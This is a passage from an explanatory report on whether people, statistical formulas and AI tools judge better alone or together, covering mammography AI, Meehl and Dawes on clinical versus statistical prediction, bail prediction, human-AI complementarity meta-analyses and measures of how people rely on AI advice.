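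On the 14 harmless cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The most likely reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a normal mammogram with three marks, none of which scored above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with it. A stricter criterion would produce both fewer hits and fewer false alarms, although here the two come from different sets of cases. Every reader also saw the cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

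Marks can improve a search even when they narrow it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1 per cent, but they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The probability that they would rate a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 per cent. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but taken at face value they raise d-prime from about 2.1 to 2.5, which a shift in the criterion could not do.

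The AI was presumably right about most of those mammograms, whereas Taib and colleagues chose many of their cases because the AI was wrong about them. Neither test set resembles a clinic, where nearly all the women are healthy, so we need a screening trial to find out whether the gains outweigh the losses.

Marks do not always narrow the search, either. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes deliberately set to be right 80 per cent of the time. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also examined more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer in total. They had read the images with boxes first, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the extra looking.

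The three radiologists responded very differently to 12 images that contained a lesion but were given no boxes. Two found slightly more of these lesions in the session with boxes, improving from seven to eight and from five to seven. The third found eight in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. This radiologist was also by far the fastest and agreed with the display in 95 per cent of all cases. Averaging the three results would have hidden most of that loss, so a test of a marking tool should include targets that the tool misses and report results for each reader.

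## Comparing expert judgement with formulas

People who consider all the relevant facts can still weigh them badly. A tool that computes a score can help, but only if it weighs the facts better than its users do.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether expert judgement or a fixed rule predicts better from the same facts about a person. Psychologists call the first clinical prediction and the second statistical prediction. The rule can be a formula, a table or a checklist, as long as the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article on his work, concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method.

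Many psychologists of the time thought the comparison made no sense because every person is unique. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. But someone who predicts that all of 100 such delinquents will reoffend will be right 80 times. An expert can beat that score only by picking out exceptions and being right about more than half of them.

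### Two reviews that seem to disagree

Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Rules did better in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Where the two are about equally accurate, the case for using a rule is that it costs less and applies the same criteria to everyone.

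Doctors did much better against formulas in a later review, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015). It covered 31 studies that tested rules for diagnosing conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis against doctors who saw the same patients. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases among the patients they cleared. Of these 36, the rule cleared more patients in 9, the doctors cleared more in 10, and there was no clear difference in 17. In 8 of the other comparisons the rule missed more cases, and in the remaining 2 it missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

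Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds (called criteria in signal detection theory). One of their studies covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. The rule cleared patients only if they had none of its warning signs.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 96% |
| Specificity | 69% | 25% |
| Patients cleared | 67% | 24% |
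| Clots among cleared patients | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| d-prime | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The rule and the doctors have almost the same d-prime, calculated here from the sensitivity and specificity. The rule looks much safer and the doctors look much more efficient because the rule was more cautious. A hospital could have got results similar to the rule's by telling its doctors to clear fewer patients.

The doctors in the 2015 review also had help in 33 of the 46 comparisons, where they filled in a structured form. Such a form can improve diagnosis by itself because it makes a doctor check every item. Many doctors also knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab whatever they said, so they could make bolder judgements. Sanders and colleagues contrast this with a French trial of a rule for ankle injuries, in which doctors who made the decision themselves sent 99.6 per cent of patients for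 an X-ray, compared with 79 per cent under the rule.

Other flaws probably favoured the rules, since researchers often applied them afterwards, when they may have known the diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The review is a good reason to test a diagnostic rule locally before trusting it, but it is weak evidence that doctors are generally as good as rules.

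### Why a copy can beat the original

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how a formula can outperform the expert it imitates. It treats the facts of a case as cues from which a judge infers the outcome.

Suppose a loan officer predicts how well 100 borrowers will repay, using their income, debts and payment history. Once the outcomes are known, a researcher fits two formulas, each of which multiplies the cues by weights and adds them up. The first formula predicts the repayments as closely as possible. The second predicts the officer's judgements. Then

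accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

Every term is a correlation:

- **Accuracy** compares the officer's judgements with the outcomes.
- **Re** compares the first formula's predictions with the outcomes. It shows how predictable repayment is from these cues.
- **Rs** compares the second formula's predictions with the officer's judgements. It shows how consistently the officer applies one policy.
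- **G** compares the two formulas' predictions with each other. It shows how well the officer's policy matches the best one.
- **C** compares the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the officer tends to depart from the policy in the right direction, perhaps after noticing something that is not among the cues.

If C is 0, G is 0.8, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7, the officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A computer that applied the officer's own policy without error would have an Rs of 1 and an accuracy of 0.48, with no extra information. The best formula would reach 0.60, so more than half of the officer's shortfall comes from inconsistency.

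Researchers use the term bootstrapping for replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 tasks with a total of almost 320,000 judgements. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their bootstrapped formulas. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, though, and the 0.64 comes from the same judgements that the researchers used to fit the formulas, which probably inflates it.

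*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) focused on 35 studies that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. The formulas again did better overall, but often only slightly. They outperformed physicians estimating the probability of heart disease by 0.07 and loan officers predicting bankruptcies by 0.03. Some judges outperformed their own formulas, including managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (by 0.08) and general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (by 0.05).

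Applying an expert's judgement more consistently doesn't help if the expert weighs the evidence wrongly. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted nine features of each and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and formulas that copied the ratings did no better. But a formula fitted to survival did predict it from the features the pathologists had noted, which suggests that they had identified useful features but combined them badly.

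### Simply adding up the facts

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that this pattern is general: experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. If so, even a crude way of combining them, such as giving every fact the same weight, might beat the experts.

The facts have to be put on the same scale before they are added together. Suppose applicants to a graduate school average 650 on the admission test, with a standard deviation of 70, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 is 1.4 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below in grades, for a total of 0.4. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 is 0.4 above on the test and 1 above in grades, for a total of 1.4, and ranks higher.

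The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes in four of the studies that Dawes summarised.

| What they predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Equal weights | Fitted formula on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
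| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. On average, these did about as well as the formulas that copied the judges, or better. This suggests that bootstrapping worked mainly because almost any consistent weighting in the right direction works, not because the judges' weights were especially valuable. Different weightings tend to produce similar rankings. For example, if two unrelated facts are on the same scale, counting the first double and counting the second double give totals that still correlate at 0.80.

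A formula fitted to past outcomes should do better than equal weights if there are enough data. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per fact, because a formula fitted to fewer cases picks up chance patterns in the sample. The fitted formula did clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. Equal weights did slightly better in the grades study, which had only nine students per fact.

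The last row is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because the 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom the admissions committee had accepted. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the committee turned away hopeless applicants.

An organisation considering an elaborate prediction product should compare it with a simple calculation as well as with its staff. In one study, 43 loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 44.4 correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 correctly, and only nine officers did better.

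### How much experts disagree

Noise can arise between experts or within one expert. Mullainathan, an economist who studies the justice system, says that in American courts different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

The professors' ratings in Dawes's last study give a rough idea of the size of the problem. On average, between five and six professors rated each student on a five-point scale. Differences between students accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and disagreement between professors about the same student accounted for the rest. Some of that disagreement may reflect real knowledge, since one professor may have supervised a student whom another had only taught in a large class.

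The lens model captures only some of this noise. Within-person noise lowers Rs, but a formula fitted to each expert would preserve every difference between their judgement policies. Correlations also ignore differences in level. If two insurance underwriters rank all risks identically but one always quotes twice as much, they have the same accuracy in the lens model, even though a customer's premium depends on which underwriter sets it. Using a single formula for everyone removes both kinds of difference.

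An organisation can measure noise by having several experts judge the same cases separately and slipping in some cases that each expert has already judged. This shows how much the experts disagree with one another and how much each expert's judgements of the same case vary. The method does not require knowing the right answer, so it works even for decisions whose outcomes take years to appear.

Formulas can still give noisy results if people enter different inputs for the same case. In one study that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, junior and senior clinicians used the same formula to score 165 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The juniors identified 20 of the 28 clots with the formula, and the seniors identified 22. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there would have been none if both groups had entered the same inputs for each patient. Some of the inputs,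 such as whether another diagnosis is just as likely, are judgements.

### What the expert may know that the formula does not

Experts often have information the formula lacks, such as a patient's grey face or a borrower's evasive answer. In the lens model, this information raises C. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. C was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). A positive C can also mean that the judge combines the listed cues in a way that simple addition does not capture.

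A C of 0.17 would raise the loan officer's accuracy from 0.34 to 0.43, still below the 0.48 that the officer's own policy would achieve if applied without error. The officer would need a C of about 0.25 to match that. Private information therefore has to be quite good to make up for this much inconsistency, though it could be weaker if the expert were more consistent.

Meehl himself described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because a broken leg is too rare to have influenced it, is easy to verify, and will almost certainly stop him from going.

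If a formula is right 90 per cent of the time, a reason to overrule it in a particular case has to raise the chance that it is wrong from 10 per cent to above 50 per cent. Few reasons are that strong, and people may overestimate how often they have one because successful exceptions are memorable. Dawes therefore recommended that clinicians write down their own predictions in advance, so that they would have a record of their failures as well as their successes.

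### Predicting what defendants will do

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning program on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, crime by released defendants would have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the number of people in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

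These figures are hard to check because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done had they been released. The program might release a man the judge jailed, since his file resembles those of released defendants who caused no trouble. But the judge may have jailed him because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. In this broken-leg case, the program would underestimate his risk because it uses only the file.

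Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. In a simplified example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and counts them as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants in each group, all with known outcomes. If the program's 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the program made better choices about whom to jail.

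This test can show whether the program is better than judges at choosing additional people to jail. It cannot show what would happen if the program released people whom even lenient judges had jailed, so the headline figures rely partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved. The figures also depend on which outcome is measured. A judge who cares mainly about violence may look inaccurate if every crime counts equally. The study is strong evidence that judges misjudge many risks, since, as Mullainathan notes, they release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. It does not show how judges respond when they see a risk score.

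Other decisions create the same gap in the data. Banks do not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and hospitals may never learn what was wrong with patients they sent home untested. Anyone comparing staff with a formula on past cases should first ask whose outcomes are missing and whether the staff's own decisions are why they are missing.

### Language models on the same cases

In Dawes's approach, people chose and coded the facts and a formula added them up, but a language model can do both. The 2026 emergency study described earlier, in which an AI model did better than two physicians when all three worked from the same health records, is close to Meehl's original comparison, except that nobody had to turn the records into numbers first.

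A language model that reads the records can also handle some "broken leg" cases, in which an unusual fact matters but an older formula has no place for it. The model can take the fact into account if someone has written it down, so the only information the expert has and the model lacks is what was never recorded. In the emergency study, hospital staff had already examined and questioned the patients and written the notes. The model interpreted those observations better than the two physicians did, but the result does not show that it could have gathered them itself.

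Language models also lack the consistency that is one of the older formulas' main advantages. A model can give different answers to the same case on different runs, or after a trivial change in wording, so it can be noisy in much the same way as a person. A fair comparison therefore requires running each case through the model several times and measuring how much its answers vary, as a noise test does for experts.

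## Deciding whether to combine person and tool

A formula or language model that is more accurate than the experts on average still gets some cases wrong, and the experts may get some of those right. Whether to use both depends on how many such cases there are and whether the experts can recognise them.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a person and a tool separately judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases for which an organisation already has the answers.

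| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 130 | 70 |

The person is right in 800 cases, or 80 per cent, and the tool in 850, or 85 per cent. They disagree in 210 cases, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. Someone who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 93 per cent. In the other 70 cases, person and tool give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them cannot help.

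If the pair keeps every answer on which the person and the tool agree, its score is 720 plus the number of disagreements it resolves correctly. Always following the tool would resolve 130 of the 210 disagreements correctly, so the pair beats the tool only if the person chooses the correct answer in more than 130 of them (62 per cent).

The combination needs only 81 correct choices to beat the person alone. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would yield about 105, for a total score of 82.5 per cent, so even a coin toss would count as augmentation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in many studies where AI helped people, the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it. Such a result shows that the tool is good, but it doesn't show that the person contributes anything.

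The 62 per cent threshold is easier to apply in terms of overrides, meaning cases where the pair chooses the person's answer over the tool's. Each correct override adds one correct answer to the tool's total and each wrong one removes one, so the pair beats the tool if more than half of the overrides are correct. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the tool is the more accurate partner and the pair never abandons an answer on which both agree. A person who overruled the tool at random in the 210 disagreements would be right only 38 per cent of the time.

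### How overlapping errors lower the ceiling

If a person and a tool score 80 and 85 per cent, combining them can offer a lot of room for improvement or none, depending on how often both are wrong about the same cases.

| Both wrong | Only person right | Only tool right | Score with perfect choice | Disagreements the person must get right to beat the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 170 | 97% | More than 59% |
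| 70 | 80 | 130 | 93% | More than 62% |
| 120 | 30 | 80 | 88% | More than 73% |
| 150 | 0 | 50 | 85% | Impossible |

The first row shows the overlap expected if the errors are unrelated. The tool would also be wrong on 15 per cent of the person's 200 errors, which is 30 cases. More overlap lowers the ceiling and makes the person's choice harder. A better tool also makes the choice harder. If the tool scored 95 per cent and the errors were unrelated, the person would have to get more than 83 per cent of the disagreements right to beat the tool alone.

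People and machines tend to make different mistakes, at least with pictures. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and several image-recognition programs classify 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat. The estimated correlation between two classifiers' underlying scores for each category was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

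The formula for combining d-primes given earlier assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent. If they have a correlation of r, it becomes

combined d-prime = √[(person² + tool² − 2 × r × person × tool) ÷ (1 − r²)],

where "person" and "tool" stand for their d-primes. Suppose each has a d-prime of 2 and scores 84 per cent alone with a neutral criterion. Together they could reach 92 per cent if r is 0, 88 per cent if it is 0.4, and 86 per cent if it is 0.7. By this calculation, a second opinion from a machine is worth about twice as much as one from an equally good colleague.

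The person and the tool also have to be similar in ability. If the tool has a d-prime of 2, the person has 1 and r is 0.5, the formula gives a combined d-prime of exactly 2, so the person adds nothing even if someone weighs both opinions perfectly. Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a program did better than two people or two programs only when the difference in their accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. Within that range, a program less accurate than a person could still be more useful than a second person.

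In that study a statistical model combined the answers using the programs' confidence scores and people's own confidence ratings (low, medium or high). It also corrected for the typical mistakes of each. On the most distorted pictures this raised the accuracy of the combination from 63.6 to 74.8 per cent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models. These results show how much useful information people and programs have between them, but a person who looks at a tool's answer and then decides may use much less of it.

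One reason is that people may count the same evidence twice. A doctor who has read a blood test may treat the AI's diagnosis as separate confirmation, although the AI relied on the same test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, called correlation neglect. If the numbers in the example above are swapped, the person has a d-prime of 2 and the tool has a d-prime of 1. When the person adds the tool's evidence as though it were independent, the combined d-prime is about 1.9, slightly worse than the person alone, even though the tool's advice is better than chance.

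The best arrangement in this model depends on how much of the tool's information the person already has:

- **Little overlap:** the person benefits even from a weak tool. As the tool improves, it eventually does better alone.
- **Moderate overlap:** a weak tool does harm, a better one helps, and a very good one does better alone.
- **High overlap:** the person should work alone until the tool is good enough to replace them. Combining the two is never best.

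All three sequences end with the tool alone because the model assumes that the tool keeps improving while people never learn to use it better. Training could delay that point.

A buyer may not know how accurate a new model is on their own cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the model's forecasts. The person is sure to benefit if the forecasts follow the truth at least to some known degree and the model's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the model has to be better, or the person worse, to guarantee a benefit.

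Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that the company has since replaced. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for a set of general forecasting questions. A problem with the data may have inflated the second figure, because the average squared error on those questions was about 0.5 for both people and model, whereas answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlations to −0.34 and 0.50, but the other instructions they tried left both positive. Even at −0.34, combining the forecasts reduced the error by only about 6 per cent compared with the people's own forecasts after statistical adjustment.

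### What the pooled experiments found

The broadest evidence on how people actually do with a tool comes from two analyses by the same team, Vaccaro and colleagues.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
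| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The 2024 review covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In both analyses, people did better with the tool than without it, but on average worse than the person or the tool alone, whichever was better. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the repeated pattern is stronger evidence than either result by itself.

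The 2024 average covers very different results. The combination outperformed both person and AI when people alone were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Results also varied by task. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did worse at choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and better at creating content such as text or images (0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

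Vaccaro and colleagues explain both this split and the hotel-review and bird results described earlier by suggesting that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The original experiment supports only part of this explanation. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used a mock AI whose errors they had concentrated in certain types of case. The team scores that Vaccaro and colleagues quote, 69 per cent for reviews and 90 per cent for birds, come from participants who received warnings about those types. On two similar species of woodpecker, people who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse than people with no AI, but those who received the warning did not.

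A similar warning about very short hotel reviews and those full of exclamation marks did not help people judge whether they were fake. People knew the AI was unreliable on these reviews but had no better way of spotting fakes. In a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone scored about 90 per cent and the AI scored 73, but using the AI did not significantly improve people's accuracy, with or without warnings. Being more accurate than the tool is therefore not enough for the combination to help, because the person has to know where the tool fails and be able to do better there.

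### Why the stronger partner matters

Campagner and colleagues give detailed counts for seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 46% |
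| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 83% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 79% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three tasks, the ones where the doctors were more accurate than the AI and more than half of their overrides were right.

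In the four failures, the doctors kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements with the AI. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer more often than not. Most of the shortfall came from ignoring good advice. This suggests almost the opposite problem from the one described by Campagner and colleagues, who call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

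The bleeding and colitis results come from a single study of 274 medical professionals. When they disagreed with the AI about bleeding, they switched to its answer in 37 per cent of the cases where it was right and 15 per cent of those where it was wrong. For colitis, the figures were 34 and 22 per cent, so they were worse at telling good advice from bad. Yet professionals using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and professionals alone only on colitis.

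The likely reason is that when people make the final decision and mostly keep their own answers, the combined score starts from theirs. If they already score higher than the tool, a few good corrections produce synergy, but if the tool scores higher, they have to give up many wrong answers just to match it. Even if higher-scoring people are no better at judging advice, this could explain much of the split in the 2024 review, where people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

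Five of the seven medical studies used a simulated AI, so its errors may overlap with the doctors' more or less than a real product's would. The large gain on spinal X-rays involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### What the 2026 update adds

In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found large augmentation when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, augmentation and synergy both mean outperforming the person alone, so the 2024 finding of synergy with stronger people has not clearly recurred with generative AI.

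In the update, augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, too few for a conclusion. Augmentation was also higher when the AI gave explanations, whereas the earlier review had found no significant effect.

These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as easier tasks or more careful designs. A trial that randomly assigned people to shared or divided work would provide better evidence.

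AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 to read in full, accepted 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent using another company's model checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but samples of 30 could easily miss an error that affects a few per cent of papers, and different models may make the same mistakes.

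Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, so the synergy figure rests on less data than the total of 1,955 effect sizes suggests. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from augmentation, possibly because some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably tested models that are now out of date.

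In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The averages are therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace, but they are a reason to test a combination before trusting it.

### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

Many of these experiments used crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments. The participants in the bird experiment earned two dollars for 15 minutes' work. They had little reason to learn how the AI behaved and no career at stake. The 2026 update found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so results from them may underestimate what professionals would gain.

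Professionals using a tool can still score far below the tool alone. In the randomised trial of physicians described earlier, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). The gains look larger in radiology. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians had 66 per cent sensitivity and 82 per cent specificity without AI, and 79 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity with it. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison did not test for synergy because it left out AI alone.

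Laboratory tasks also tend to give the person and the tool the same information. In real work, experts have information that the tool lacks, which should increase the number of cases where only the person is right. A field experiment can include that advantage.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At 1,891 bail hearings, chance determined whether the judge saw a computed recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the defendant without payment. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about six percentage points more often but did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. They were harsher, and following them would have meant demanding cash from more people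 who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

The judge alone therefore did as well as the combination and better than the tool alone. The tool was a simple score based on nine factors, including age and criminal history, so a better program, such as the one in the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, might still help. But Dyevre's review of the wider evidence, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

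### Reasons other than accuracy

An organisation may have good reasons to keep a person even if accuracy falls. Suppose the person overrules the tool in 60 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 25 of them. The pair then gets ten more cases wrong than the tool would alone. If the 25 correct overrides caught cancers the tool had missed, and the 35 wrong ones led only to unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would probably accept the extra errors. The organisation should weight each error by the harm it causes before comparing totals.

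Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that combining a person with a tool can improve overall accuracy and still produce worse results for some groups of people. It can also make it less clear who is accountable, or exhaust the staff who have to check the tool. They argue that the size of the gain matters too, because a tiny improvement may not justify slower decisions and more training.

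These arguments can also count against keeping a person. A person kept for accountability needs enough time and information to disagree with the tool. If the person is kept for fairness, the organisation should measure errors for each group with and without them, since a human reviewer may add bias as well as remove it.

### A rule for choosing

An organisation can base the choice on its own cases:

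1. Take cases with known answers, have staff judge them without the tool, and run the tool on the same cases. Count how often both are right, only one is right, and neither is. With the figures in the first table, 100 cases would produce only about 21 disagreements, too few to distinguish a person who resolves 62 per cent correctly from one who resolves 75 per cent, so the sample should run to many hundreds.
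2. If there are hardly any cases where only the person is right, use the tool alone, provided that law, ethics and safety allow it.
3. If there are hardly any where only the tool is right, leave the decision to the person.
4. If there are plenty of both, let staff use the tool on new cases. Keep the combination if it beats the better partner alone, after weighting errors by their cost, and if the gain is worth the extra time.
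5. If it does not, use the better partner alone or try dividing the work, for example by giving each the type of case it handles best.
6. If a person has to make the decision in any case, compare the combination with the person alone, and do without the tool if it brings no worthwhile gain.

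## Measuring whether people rely on the tool when they should

When a person and a tool together do worse than the tool alone, their score does not show why. The person may be ignoring good advice, accepting bad advice or both, and the remedies differ. An organisation therefore has to record what people do with the advice in each case.

### Recording a first answer

In the standard procedure, the person judges a case without help, sees the tool's advice and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from one to seven. Next, they read the AI's prediction and explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted to show they had read it. They then made a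 second prediction and rated their confidence again.

The first answer is necessary because people can agree with a tool without having used it. In the 1,000-case example from the previous section, the person and the tool give the same answer in 790 cases before the person sees any advice. Someone who never looked at the advice would therefore appear to follow it 79 per cent of the time. They would also appear to have good judgement, agreeing with 85 per cent of the tool's right answers (720 of 850) but only 47 per cent of its wrong ones (70 of 150). Following the tool more often when it is right is evidence of discrimination only in cases where the person and the tool disagree at first.

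### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far the person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a surveyor values a house at £300,000, the tool's estimate is £340,000, and the surveyor settles on £310,000. The weight of advice is 10,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the surveyor had ignored the tool and 1 if the surveyor had adopted its estimate. Some researchers ignore the signs of the differences, which makes a move away from the advice look like a move towards it.

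The measure does not show whether the move improved the estimate, as Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence*. If the house sells for £295,000, the surveyor should have ignored the tool. A test should therefore also compare the errors of the first and final estimates.

When the answer is a number, giving the tool's advice the same weight every time can work well. If the surveyor's errors and the tool's are unrelated and typically the same size, always averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so when the two disagree, the surveyor has to choose between them.

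### Correction and resistance

For yes-or-no cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the correction rate and the resistance rate:

- **Correction rate:** the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after seeing right advice.
- **Resistance rate:** the share of right first answers that the person keeps after seeing wrong advice.

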